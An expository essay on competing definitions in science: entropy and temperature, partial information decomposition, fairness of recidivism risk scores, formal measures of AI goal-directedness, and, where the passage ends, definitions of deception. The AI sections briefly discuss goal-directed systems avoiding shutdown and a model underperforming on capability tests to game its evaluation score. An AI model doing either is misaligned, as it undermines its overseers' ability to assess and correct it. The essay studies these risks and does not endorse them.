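Dunkel and Hilbert's main argument is that an entropy must predict the correct pressure. A quantum particle in a one-dimensional box of length L has possible energies E = an²/L², where a is a constant and n is a positive whole number. Shortening the box raises the energy, so the particle pushes on the wall with a force of −dE/dL = 2E/L. In thermodynamics, this force should also equal T times the rate at which S changes with L. Gibbs's formula uses the number of states with energy E or less, Ω = n = L√(E/a), which gives kT = 2E and the correct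 force of 2E/L. Boltzmann's formula uses ω = L/(2√(aE)), which gives kT = −2E and a force of −2E/L, as if the particle were pulling the wall inward. Dunkel and Hilbert proved that the Gibbs entropy passes this kind of test for isolated systems of any size.

Frenkel and Warren (2014), in *Gibbs, Boltzmann, and negative temperatures*, replied that temperature must meet a more basic requirement, which is that two bodies in thermal equilibrium have the same temperature. If two bodies can exchange energy, the number of joint states in which they have energies E₁ and E₂ is proportional to ω₁(E₁)ω₂(E₂). The most probable division of energy maximizes this product, and there the bodies' Boltzmann temperatures are equal but their Gibbs temperatures may differ. The ten atoms with an energy of 7 have a Gibbs temperature of about 22. If they touched a large body of gas at that temperature, they would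 lose energy until they had about 4.9 units on average, although the equal Gibbs temperatures imply that no heat should flow.

Frenkel and Warren also proved that the Boltzmann entropy passes Dunkel and Hilbert's test in the limit of very large systems, and they thought it unreasonable to expect thermodynamics to apply to a single particle. Dunkel and Hilbert had already rejected this defense. They argued that a theory that fails in the simplest cases is a poor foundation for complicated ones, just as physicists would not trust an equation for large atoms that gave the wrong results for hydrogen.

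Both sides argued that the laws of thermodynamics supported their definition. Hilbert, Hänggi and Dunkel (2014), in *Thermodynamic laws in isolated systems*, compared the common definitions and found that, for a broad class of systems, only the Gibbs entropy satisfies the zeroth, first and second laws together. This seems to contradict Frenkel and Warren, who hold that the Gibbs entropy fails the zeroth law, which concerns equilibrium. They disagree partly because they expect different things of a temperature. Frenkel and Warren want to predict which way heat will flow between two bodies by comparing their temperatures. Dunkel and Hilbert emphasize what a thermometer shows once it is in contact with a system, which for a gas thermometer is the Gibbs temperature of the system and thermometer combined.

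Other results connect the two temperatures. If C is the heat capacity calculated from the Gibbs temperature, then

T_B = T_G / (1 − k/C).

For an ordinary object, C is enormously larger than k, so the two temperatures are practically equal. *On the dispute between Boltzmann and Gibbs entropy* (2016) proves that in the limit of large systems they coincide wherever the Boltzmann temperature is positive. Wherever it is negative, the Gibbs temperature is infinite in that limit. This is a serious drawback for large systems, because the Gibbs temperature cannot distinguish between two such bodies even if heat would flow from one to the other.

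Neither side disputes the experiment on the ultracold gas. Dunkel and Hilbert accept that its method measures the Boltzmann temperature, and deny only that this is the absolute temperature. But the choice of definition affects the calculated efficiency of engines. Suppose an engine takes 100 joules from a body at a negative temperature and 50 joules from one at a positive temperature, and turns all 150 joules into work. Frenkel and Warren divide that work by the 100 joules from the hotter body, which is the one at a negative temperature, and get an efficiency of 150 percent. They add that this allows no perpetual motion, because preparing the body at a negative temperature takes work. Dunkel and Hilbert consider such figures misleading.

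More recent work has not settled which definition of entropy is best. Strasberg and Schindler (2024), in *Comparative Microscopic Study of Entropies and their Production*, simulated two quantum systems exchanging energy and calculated eleven kinds of entropy throughout. Gibbs-type entropies could violate the second law when one system allowed negative temperatures. When one had a negative heat capacity, meaning that it cooled as it gained energy, both Gibbs-type and Boltzmann-type entropies could violate the law.

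Another response is to look for a formula that passes both sides' tests. *Taking the temperature of quantum many-body scars* (2025) cites a 2024 paper by A. Govind Rajan that proposes counting states in a band whose width is relative to the energy E. If the width is proportional to E, the particle in the box pushes on the wall with the correct force, and the ten atoms still have a negative temperature. Until physicists agree on such a formula, it is reasonable to use Boltzmann's to predict heat flow between large bodies and Gibbs's to calculate the pressure in a small isolated system.

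### Information from two sources

The conflict over temperature came from requirements that ordinary systems satisfy together. For one concept in information theory, mathematicians have proved that the requirements conflict. The concept concerns what two sources, S₁ and S₂, reveal about a target T. Mutual information measures how much they reveal separately and together, but not how much of it they have in common. In 2010 Paul Williams and Randall Beer proposed dividing it into parts, a method now known as partial information decomposition:

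I(S₁, S₂; T) = shared + unique₁ + unique₂ + joint
I(S₁; T) = shared + unique₁
I(S₂; T) = shared + unique₂

The joint part is the information available only from both sources together. When the eavesdropper needed both the electricity use and the radio signal to learn a secret bit, the whole bit was joint. If the target is a coin toss and both sources are copies of it, the whole bit is shared. But there are only three equations for the four unknown parts, so someone has to define one part, usually the shared one, before calculating the others.

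Suppose the sources are two independent fair coins and the target records both results. Each coin gives 1 bit about the target, and together they give 2 bits. Many people would say the coins share no information, so each gives 1 unique bit. Williams and Beer's measure instead gives 1 bit of shared information, no unique information and 1 bit of joint information.

For each possible state of the target, Williams and Beer's measure finds how much each source reveals about that state and keeps the smaller amount, then averages these amounts across states. If both coins land heads, seeing either one raises the probability of that result from 1/4 to 1/2, which counts as 1 bit. The other three results also give 1 bit each, so the average is 1 bit. Critics object that the coins provide equal amounts of different information. They require the shared part to be zero in this case, a condition called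 independent identity. Williams and Beer's number is still a sensible measure of how much someone would learn, on average, from seeing only the source that is less informative about the result that occurred, but it doesn't show whether the sources repeat each other.

A third source makes the problem worse. Let S₃ record whether the two coins match, and let the target record all three sources. Any two sources determine the third, so the target contains only 2 bits. Any two are also independent, so by independent identity they share no information about the target. Each source therefore gives 1 bit that no other source gives by itself, and in Williams and Beer's scheme these are three separate parts, totaling 3 bits. If all the parts must add up to the target's 2 bits, the remaining parts must total −1 bit, and a negative amount of information is hard to interpret.

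Therefore, no measure within this scheme can satisfy independent identity and also have parts that are never negative and add up to the total. *The Whole Is Less than the Sum of Parts* (2025) uses a three-source system to argue that the adding-up rule is the one to relax. *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) supports this with two systems that differ in total information but have identical parts under any decomposition of this kind that satisfies the other axioms. So no formula for combining the parts, by addition or otherwise, can always recover the total.

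Rejecting independent identity also requires rejecting a chain rule for shared information. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) considers such a rule, under which what two sources share about a pair of facts is what they share about the first fact, plus what they share about the second once the first is known. In the example of the two independent coins, the second coin reveals nothing about the first, so they share nothing about the first. Once the first coin's result is known, that coin has nothing left to reveal about the second, so they share nothing about the second either. The chain rule therefore implies that the coins share nothing, and anyone who accepts Williams and Beer's 1 bit has to reject it. This is a large concession because ordinary mutual information obeys a chain rule.

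Williams and Beer label each part of the information by the groups of sources that can each supply it, and arrange the labels in a lattice. There are 4 parts for two sources and 18 for three. *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) argues that the lattice structure causes the inconsistency, in which case a better measure of shared information would not remove it.

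Someone who believes in a single right definition can still answer these theorems by arguing that one of the requirements was never part of the concept. For example, people expect the parts of a cake to add up to the whole, but they may have no good reason to expect this of information.

### Fair predictions

Researchers in information theory can postpone choosing a definition, but anyone who uses software to make predictions about people is already applying some definition of fairness. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely criminal defendants are to reoffend. It reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had labeled Black defendants higher-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. The company that made COMPAS replied that the label was about equally accurate for both groups.

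These two claims can both be true. Suppose a program flags people as likely to reoffend in two groups of 1,000 people each. In each group, its precision is 0.8, meaning that 80 percent of the people it flags do reoffend, and its miss rate is 0.2, meaning that it fails to flag 20 percent of those who reoffend. The groups have different base rates, which are the proportions who reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
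|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged, and reoffend | 400 | 160 |
| Flagged, but do not reoffend | 100 | 40 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 5% |

Someone in group A who will not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged as someone like that in group B. The program's designer cannot fix this while keeping the precision and miss rates as they are, because for a base rate p

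false-positive rate = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − precision)/precision] × (1 − miss rate).

If the false-positive rate were 5 percent in both groups and the miss rate stayed at 20 percent, the precision, or share of flags that are correct, would be about 94 percent in group A and 80 percent in group B.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves a similar result for programs that give each person a score between 0 and 1. The first condition, calibration, requires that in each group 30 percent of people with a score of 0.3 reoffend, and likewise for every other score. The second requires that people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and the third requires the same of people who do not reoffend. A program can meet all three conditions only if the base rates are equal or its predictions are perfect.

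The proof is short. Let y be the average score of people who reoffend and x the average score of people who do not. Calibration implies that the scores in a group add up to the number of people in it who reoffend, so a group with base rate p must satisfy

(1 − p)x + py = p.

For a base rate of 50 percent this becomes x + y = 1, and for 20 percent it becomes 4x + y = 1. Both equations hold only if x = 0 and y = 1, so the program must give a score of 1 to everyone who will reoffend and 0 to everyone else.

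In 2021 the philosopher Brian Hedden used an example about coins to argue that some of these conditions are not requirements of fairness. In a version of it, 100 people sit in each of two rooms. In room A, 80 of them hold coins that land heads 60 percent of the time, and 20 hold coins that land heads 10 percent of the time. In room B the numbers are reversed. A program that knows each coin's bias predicts heads for everyone with a 60 percent coin and tails for everyone else. On average, its predictions of heads are right 60 percent of the time in both rooms. But in room A it wrongly predicts heads for 32 of the 50 people whose coins land tails, a false-positive rate of 64 percent, while in room B it does so for 8 of 80, or 10 percent. Each prediction depends only on the person's coin, not the room, so it is hard to see whom the program treats unfairly.

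Hedden's example is a good reason not to treat equal false-positive rates as part of the definition of fairness, though they can still be useful evidence. Courts don't know anyone's true risk, and they usually learn of reoffending only through an arrest or conviction. If the police catch offenders in one group more often, the recorded base rates will differ even if the true ones are the same. A program could then be perfectly calibrated to the records and still overestimate that group's risk. The theorem still holds for the recorded data, but it doesn't show that the program is fair.

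Exact equality may also be unnecessary. With base rates of 50 and 45 percent, and the same precision and miss rates as before, the false-positive rates are 20 and about 16 percent. Some people would accept that difference in exchange for equal precision. But when base rates are far apart, every available compromise leaves a large gap in at least one measure.

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, has argued that reformers should look beyond the prediction to the inequalities that make base rates differ and the decisions that follow from a score. A false positive does much less damage if a flag leads to an offer of help than if it leads to jail. Such reforms can make the choice between definitions less important, although the impossibility results still hold.

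### Comparing the cures

Splitting the concept of force worked well because physicists don't have to choose between momentum and kinetic energy and can use both to analyze the same collision. Splitting "fair" into equal precision and equal false-positive rates would make the argument about COMPAS clearer. But a court still has to decide whether to release each defendant, and more exact terms don't settle which kind of equality to give up.

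Choosing a definition by its purpose works for temperature, because predicting heat flow and calculating the pressure of one particle are separate tasks. The choice is harder when one number has to serve several purposes. A judge should be able to use a risk score to assess how dangerous a defendant is, which requires calibration, but the burden of the score's mistakes should also fall evenly. People may agree on both purposes and still disagree about which matters more.

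The theorems about shared information show that researchers must give up an axiom, but not which one. In practice, the choice again depends on the purpose. A researcher who wants to divide a total as in a pie chart needs parts that are never negative and always add up, and must then accept that independent coins can share information. Someone who wants to know whether two neurons send the brain the same message should keep independent identity and accept that the total may not divide into such parts.

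Reporting the result under each definition is often the easiest remedy, and it shows most directly how much the answer depends on the definition. Strasberg and Schindler did this for eleven entropies without recommending any of them, and an auditor can do it for a program's precision, miss rates and false-positive rates. Whoever does this should choose the definitions before seeing the results, so that they can't report only the ones that support their case. This is enough for a scientist who can leave the question open, but not for someone who has to act.

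When a theorem guarantees that rival definitions agree, calculating one of them is enough. The two measures of force rank bodies of equal mass in the same order, and the two temperatures coincide for large systems whose Boltzmann temperature is positive. When groups have equal base rates, equal precision and miss rates guarantee equal false-positive rates. The conflicts began when people applied the definitions outside these conditions. A physicist who makes this mistake can often correct it later, for example by converting one temperature into the other. A court has more reason to check the conditions before it starts using a program, because it cannot give back the months that a defendant spent in jail.

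## Agency and goal-directedness in AI systems

*Goal-directedness* usually means the tendency to pursue a goal. *Agency* is broader and often also implies acting without outside control. Researchers have proposed several formal definitions of what it means for an AI system to pursue goals, and these can disagree. Unlike the designers of a risk score for courts, who know which event it should predict, these researchers have no event to check. Whether a system pursues goals matters for safety because acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown help with nearly any goal, so a system that pursues goals competently may do both even if nobody intended it to.

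Most of the formal definitions develop the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that people are justified in ascribing beliefs and desires to a system when this helps them predict what it does. For example, the easiest way to predict a chess program's moves is to assume that it wants to win, whereas Newton's laws predict a falling stone's path better than the assumption that it wants to reach the ground.

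### Agents, devices and rocks

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. They describe a device by a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an agent by a goal that it optimizes. Starting from even odds, Bayes's theorem gives

P(agent | behavior) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device),

where M_agent is the average probability of the behavior over all the goals under consideration, and M_device is the average over all the rules.

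In the experiments in "Agents and Devices", a triangle moves around a grid that contains four balloons, each of which could be its goal. Suppose the triangle takes ten steps straight toward the red balloon without reaching it. In the simplest version of the model, these steps have a probability of about 1/44 if the triangle is an agent and 1/286 if it is a device, so the model gives a probability of 0.87 that it is an agent. If all the balloons were directly behind the triangle, the probability that it is an agent would be less than 0.001.

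In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Kenton, Kumar and colleagues object that this method uses only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe behaves as if it were trying to stop the water. The paper instead defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions affected the world differently. The rock is not an agent under this definition because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

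"Discovering Agents" illustrates its definition of an agent with a mouse on the middle square of three. The mouse can choose to go left or right, but ice makes it slip the wrong way 25 percent of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left, so the mouse gets it with probability (0.75)(0.9) + (0.25)(0.1) = 0.70 if it chooses right, and 0.30 if it chooses left. An experimenter can lower the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, give the mouse time to learn, and see whether it starts choosing left.

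Another experiment distinguishes the mouse's goal from its means of reaching it. The experimenter makes the cheese equally easy to get from every square. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, its position mattered to it only as a means to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues designed their definition to help safety researchers draw correct causal diagrams of AI systems. They proved that such experiments recover the right diagram under five assumptions, including that agents always choose optimally.

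Whether something counts as an agent under this definition depends on where one draws the system's boundary. A thermostat would not adapt if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, so it is not an agent, but the thermostat and its designers together are. A neural network that no longer learns is usually not an agent either, though its training process is. Orseau and colleagues lean the other way on AlphaGo's policy network, which chooses moves in the game of go without looking ahead. They think it strongly invites an intentional description, because "it wants to win" is much shorter than a list of its weights.

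### Prediction, random rewards and unused skill

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, wanted a matter of degree instead of a yes or no. They also found the earlier causal definition arbitrary, because it can find an agent in one diagram of the mouse and none in another diagram of essentially the same situation. Their measure starts from a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. For every level of average utility that a policy could reach, they find the policy that reaches it while otherwise being as random as possible, following Jaynes's maximum-entropy principle. They then take whichever of these policies best predicts the system's choices, and measure how much better it predicts them than random guessing does. For one choice among n actions, the score is

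max E[ln m(action) − ln(1/n)],

where m ranges over the maximum-entropy policies and E is the average over the system's actual choices. If there are two actions, one right and one wrong, and the system chooses the right one with probability p, this becomes

ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

A mouse that goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time scores 0.19 nats, and one that always does scores 0.69.

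MacDermott and colleagues' score measures the evidence that a policy is pursuing a goal. In one test, they used a grid with a cliff and widened the goal from one square to four. The best policy's score fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of aiming at it. When the goal is unknown, they can instead search for the utility function that best predicts the policy's behavior. The score then stayed between 32 and 36, because the policy still headed for the nearest goal squares.

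*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) aims for a measure that is easier to compute. A policy's score is the probability of getting it by optimizing for randomly chosen rewards, divided by the probability of getting it by choosing a policy at random. Suppose a robot moves between two rooms, staying or switching at each step, and each of the four possible moves has a random reward. If distant rewards count for enough, "stay wherever you are" is almost never the best policy, because staying in one room nearly always earns more reward than staying in the other. That policy scores close to 0, while "go to the first room and stay there" scores about 1.4. A stricter version rewards only a few moves, so that a good policy has to look further ahead.

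For large networks, Xu and Rivera estimate the ratio with a classifier. They fine-tuned copies of the language model Llama 2 on math problems, giving some copies feedback on every token (roughly, every word) and others feedback on a single random token. The classifier learned to tell the two kinds apart from their activations, the numbers inside a network as it processes text, and it still worked on models fine-tuned on different problems. It does not identify a model's goal. The link to goal-directedness is also weak, because a model that gets feedback on one token gets much less feedback overall, and the classifier may have detected that difference.

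Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, complain that earlier measures confuse pursuing a goal with being good at it. They define goal-directedness as a system's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal:

GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀).

Here R is the system's average performance, R₀ is the performance of random choices, and R_c is the best performance the system's capabilities allow, estimated by testing it on parts of the task separately.

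In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks after measuring them with an inaccurate instrument. Every model tested in the spring of 2025 measured each block fewer times when the measurement was a step toward building something than when it was asked only for the height. Most models therefore scored below 1. The models ranked in roughly the same order across four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable trait.

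### Two systems that change places

MacDermott et al. and Everitt et al. proposed measures of goal-directedness that can rank the same systems in opposite orders. Suppose two systems repeatedly choose between two actions, only one of which is right each time, so random choices succeed 50 percent of the time. System A succeeds 60 percent of the time, which is the best it can do because it is bad at telling which action is right. System B succeeds 90 percent of the time but could reach 100 percent.

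The predictive score of MacDermott and colleagues is about 0.02 nats for A and 0.37 for B. The capability-relative score of Everitt and colleagues is (0.6 − 0.5)/(0.6 − 0.5) = 1 for A and (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.8 for B. Knowing the system's goal helps more in predicting B's next choice than A's, but A makes fuller use of its capabilities.

| System | Success rate | Predictive score (nats) | Capability-relative score |
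|---|---|---|---|
| A, limited by its own judgment | 60% | 0.02 | 1 |
| A, limited by ice | 60% | 0.69 | 1 |
| B | 90% | 0.37 | 0.8 |
| C, which could reach 100% | 10% | 0.37 | −0.8 |

The reversal depends on what limits A. In the second row, A always chooses correctly but slips on ice 40 percent of the time. Its choices are perfectly predictable, so its predictive score rises to the maximum of 0.69 nats and it ranks above B on both measures. An evaluator who records only how often A succeeds cannot tell these two versions of A apart.

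System C reliably picks the wrong action. Its behavior is as predictable as B's, so C counts as equally goal-directed under the predictive score. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one can give such systems a negative score instead. The predictive score also grows with the number of decisions. Over 20 independent choices, A's score would total 0.40 nats, which is more than B's score for one choice.

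By Kenton and colleagues' definition, an experimenter cannot tell from these numbers whether A or B is an agent. The experimenter would have to change which action leads to success and see whether each system changes its choices.

### The case against an objective measure

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. They begin with variations on the mouse-and-cheese example, meant mainly as objections to the predictive measure.

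In one variation there is no cheese, so every strategy is equally good and wandering at random looks the same as pursuing cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that, under the measure, any agent is goal-directed toward anything it cannot influence. In another variation, a stone that cannot move replaces the mouse. In a third, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes.

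MacDermott and colleagues had already answered the first case with a theorem that a system scores 0 if its decisions cannot affect utility. When all policies do equally well, the most random policy that does that well chooses completely at random, so knowing the goal doesn't help predict behavior. The same reasoning covers the black hole, because the stone has only one option and its score therefore cannot exceed ln 1 = 0. Rajcic and Søgaard know of the theorem, but object that 0 is also the highest possible score in such a case, so all behaviors are equally goal-directed toward the missing cheese. That is true but harmless, because a score of 0 means that none of them is goal-directed toward it at all.

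The objection about granularity is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or any food. If that piece is the only food in the grid, these goals all predict the same movements. An experimenter can test whether the mouse wants cheese or any food by putting cheese at one end and bread at the other, but there is always a finer distinction to test, such as cheddar or mozzarella.

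MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure depends heavily on which variables a researcher considers. At one extreme, every deterministic policy has the maximum score with respect to its own actions, so measuring how goal-directed a language model is toward the text it writes would be pointless. They treat a score as a measure of how much evidence of goal-directedness the chosen variables provide, so a low score does not show that a system has no goals.

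Both sides therefore agree that the score is relative to a choice of variables. This doesn't make it subjective, because researchers who fix the same variables and environment should all calculate the same number. Kolmogorov complexity depends on the choice of programming language, but a theorem limits the effect of that choice to a constant. No similar limit applies to the goal-directedness score, since the same policy can score 0 for one set of variables and the maximum for another. Rajcic and Søgaard are right to the extent that no one can say how goal-directed a system is without specifying the variables and the environment.

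They also argue that the measure breaks down when agents respond to one another. If two mice compete for the cheese and move at once, each seeing what the other decides, the causal diagram contains a loop. The loop disappears if each mouse sees only the other's previous move. MacDermott and colleagues could also treat the second mouse as part of the first one's environment and score the first mouse against it. This would still miss some strategic behavior, such as when one mouse walks away from the cheese and the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Such cases make goal-directedness hard to calculate, but they don't show that it is subjective.

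Goals are also hard to identify by looking inside a system. Two networks can pursue the same goal in completely different ways, and a mouse that looks only for something yellow may be heading for cheese without representing cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier could not tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. This is evidence against reading goals directly from weights, but it is weaker evidence against Xu and Rivera's approach, because their classifier used activations and did not try to tell one goal from another.

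Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combined evidence from a model's behaviour with evidence from its internals. They had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate to a goal square in grids described in text. They also trained a classifier to reconstruct a map of the grid from the model's activations. The map was right for roughly 70 percent of cells. On average, 58 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on this map, so the model may often have been pursuing its goal with an inaccurate representation of the grid.

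Some of these matches were probably due to chance. The match rate was 88 percent on fairly open grids, where often two of the four possible moves are right, and 37 percent in mazes, where usually only one is. It is also unclear whether the model used the map, because editing activations where the classifier read them did not change the model's moves. The model's behavior was ambiguous too. When Arghal and colleagues added a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17 percent of runs, perhaps because keys matter in the games described in its training data.

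Rajcic and Søgaard would rather observe how systems behave in realistic simulations with other agents. They still accept the existing measures as heuristics if researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures only where they fit. This is good advice, but it also applies to simulations, because researchers must still decide what to look for in them.

### A profile instead of a score

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compared seven definitions of AI agents, the oldest from 1995, and found some form of autonomy in all of them. They propose giving each system a profile that rates it on separate scales for autonomy, efficacy (its ability to affect the world), goal complexity and generality. The autonomy scale adapts the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars, starting with systems that can act only as someone dictates.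 Kasirzadeh and Gabriel profiled AlphaGo, a Waymo self-driving car, ChatGPT-3.5, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with access to software tools.

These profiles are meant to help people choose safeguards. A self-driving car needs little supervision but can only drive, while a chatbot can discuss almost anything but may be unable to act outside the conversation. Knowing which of them is more of an agent overall would not help a regulator. Wiesner and Ladyman's account of complexity as a collection of features has the same advantage. But a profile does not replace the formal definitions, because rating the complexity of a system's goals requires some way to identify those goals.

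Later work has adopted this approach and added to the list of properties. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) notes the lack of consensus, adopts Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's definition, and varies only autonomy in its experiments. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and tests, treats goal-directed behavior as one dimension among several and divides it into five components. One is intentionality, for which it describes a test that draws on American case law. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) counts a system as agentic if it is persistent, autonomous and goal-directed and operates in an open environment.

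By contrast, Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, argue that agency requires more than autonomy and goal-directedness. They also require that a system's actions come from its beliefs and desires, follow rationally from its model of the world, and be explainable by its internal states. The last requirement is odd, because a system might become more of an agent when researchers get better tools for inspecting it.

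Wilson and colleagues measure agency by empowerment, the largest amount of information that a system's actions can carry about what it will observe next. If a system A slips on ice 40 percent of the time, its empowerment for one step is 0.02 nats, compared with 0.69 for a system that never slips. Empowerment falls because A has less control over what happens, but A's predictive score stays at its maximum because it depends on how consistently A chooses.

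### What the definitions share

The formal definitions agree on a few points. A system that chooses at random regardless of the consequences scores 0 on both the predictive and the capability-relative measures. Kenton and colleagues would not count it as an agent either, because it would not adapt if those consequences changed. Multiplying all utilities by the same positive number changes none of these results.

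At least one more substantial theorem carries over. MacDermott and colleagues proved that if a system can affect next week only through tomorrow, it is at least as goal-directed toward tomorrow's state as toward next week's. For any utility function over next week's state, they constructed one over tomorrow's that gives every policy the same average utility. The same construction works for the capability-relative score if the goal is chosen to maximize that score, because the score depends on a goal only through each policy's average utility. Evaluators using either definition can therefore look for long-term goals without observing the distant future.

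The definitions by MacDermott, Orseau, and Xu and their colleagues all compare how probable a behavior is if the system has a goal with how probable it is otherwise. They differ mainly in the alternative to having a goal. Orseau and colleagues use devices that follow rules, while the other two groups use random choice, which usually makes the behavior less probable than rules do.

In the two-action case, a simple formula connects the predictive and capability-relative scores. If g is the capability-relative score and c is the highest success rate the system can reach, its actual success rate is

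p = 1/2 + g(c − 1/2),

and putting this p into the earlier formula gives the predictive score. If two systems have the same c and both do at least as well as chance, the two measures therefore rank them in the same order. Ranking by either measure is safe for systems of equal ability, just as momentum and kinetic energy rank bodies of equal mass alike.

Safety decisions often involve systems of unequal ability. Suppose a company can closely monitor only one of A and B. If the company is worried about what they can do now, B is the greater risk because it reaches its goal more often. But if the company is about to improve A's judgment, A may soon be the greater risk. If the upgrade raised A's ceiling to 100 percent and left its capability-relative score at 1, A would always succeed, while B would still fail 10 percent of the time. However, the score might change with the upgrade. Everitt and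 colleagues found that models ranked in a similar order across tasks, which does not show that a model keeps its score when it improves.

A yes-or-no definition can matter even more, because it can determine whether a safety rule applies. If a rule covered only agents, and regulators looked for adaptation only in the finished network, a network that had stopped learning could fall outside the rule while remaining as dangerous as before. Kenton and colleagues avoid this by recommending that people often include the training process in the system when they look for goal-directed behavior. With a graded measure, an evaluator can at least report several scores, but as with fairness, anyone who has to act on them must still decide which matters most.

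### What a theorem prover could settle

*Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, treats the mathematical definitions of *goal* and *belief* as unfinished. AI systems can now prove difficult theorems, with a computer checking every step, so they could probably find many more connections between the existing definitions.

One such theorem might relate prediction to adaptation. Suppose the cheese is always on the right and a mouse always goes right. The mouse gets the maximum predictive score, 0.69 nats, even if it is as inflexible as the rock in the pipe. But if researchers calculate the score over an equal mixture of grids with the cheese on the right and on the left, the inflexible mouse succeeds half the time and scores 0, while a mouse that adapts still scores 0.69. In this example, the predictive measure then agrees with the definition of Kenton and colleagues. MacDermott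 and colleagues suggest extending their measure to altered environments but leave this to future work. A theorem prover could establish when the two definitions agree in general, or find a system on which they differ.

No theorem can settle which definition an evaluator should use. The example of A and B proves that two of the definitions are not equivalent, but the evaluator still has to choose between them. A characterization theorem could narrow the choice to a few questions whose answers depend on what the evaluator is worried about, such as whether poor judgment should lower a system's score, or whether reliably avoiding an outcome counts as being directed toward it.

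### Describing a system and training one

Everitt and colleagues suggest that developers could use their measure to monitor systems, or to make them more autonomous by training them to score higher. They acknowledge that such training could increase the risk. Training also demands more of the definition than monitoring does, because it favors anything that raises the score, whether or not it improves what the score was meant to measure.

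System B can raise its capability-relative score from 0.8 to 1 without pursuing its goal any harder if it does worse on separate tests of its abilities, so that evaluators estimate its ceiling as 90 percent. A model that hid its abilities this way would also raise the question of deception.

The predictive score has a similar weakness when developers use it to make a system less goal-directed. If a system that always succeeds starts making the wrong choice 10 percent of the time, its score falls from 0.69 to 0.37 nats, although it still achieves its goal 90 percent of the time. Training could also lower the score for every variable the developers included while the system pursued something they had left out.

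A measure therefore has to meet a higher standard as a training target than as a description. A descriptive measure must be accurate for the systems that evaluators examine, and an occasional error may do little harm. A target must also be accurate for any system that training could produce, which is why Wentworth wants "true names" for concepts such as *goal*. Small errors would do little damage, but the errors in these examples are large, and training could easily produce systems where they occur.

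A measure of goal-directedness must meet a higher standard the more heavily someone uses it to optimize. Training a model on the measure for millions of steps involves far more optimization than using it to choose the least goal-directed of three finished models. Having several definitions helps because developers can train on one and check the result with another. For example, if a system's capability-relative score rises during training, they can check whether its performance also rose or only its measured abilities fell.

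Companies also have a reason to design their systems to fall below legal thresholds. If a law required extra safeguards above a certain level of autonomy, a company could add a person who approves every action without reading it. The system would then count as less autonomous, but it would do almost exactly what it did before.

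## Deception by AI systems

A model that hides its abilities from evaluators misleads them, but researchers disagree about whether that alone makes it deceptive. They have borrowed some definitions of deception from philosophy and biology and written others for AI. These definitions differ mainly on whether a deceiver must intend to mislead.

### What the definitions require

*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional philosophical definition, under which to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. A person whose lie nobody believes has therefore lied without deceiving anyone. A person can also deceive without lying. Suppose John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She went on a date with Valentino last night, but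 she answers, truthfully, that he has been sick for two weeks. If John concludes that she hasn't seen Valentino, she has deceived him. Some philosophers think a person can deceive others by mistake, while many would say that such a person only misleads them.

Definitions of deception that require an intention rule out much deception by animals. Fallis and Lewis (2017), in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, observe that fireflies and butterflies simply evolved to mislead their predators or prey. The philosopher Brian Skyrms instead defined deception in signaling games, where a sender knows the state of the world and a receiver sees only the sender's signal. According to *Comment on "Deception as Cooperation"*, Skyrms counts a signal as misleading if it lowers the receiver's probability for the true state or raises it for a false one. He counts a misleading signal as deceptive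 if it also benefits the sender.

This definition may be too broad. Suppose a weather app has only two symbols, a sun and an umbrella, and shows the umbrella for both rain and snow. If it rains on 30 percent of days and snows on 10 percent, seeing the umbrella on a snowy day raises a user's estimate of the probability of rain from 30 to 75 percent. The app's makers benefit because people find it useful, but nobody would call it deceptive. Martínez, in *Deception as Cooperation*, similarly objects that Skyrms's definition classifies some perfectly cooperative signaling as deceptive. Signaling theorists also have rival definitions, and *Behavioural Deception and Formal Models of Communication* discusses three kinds before proposing another.

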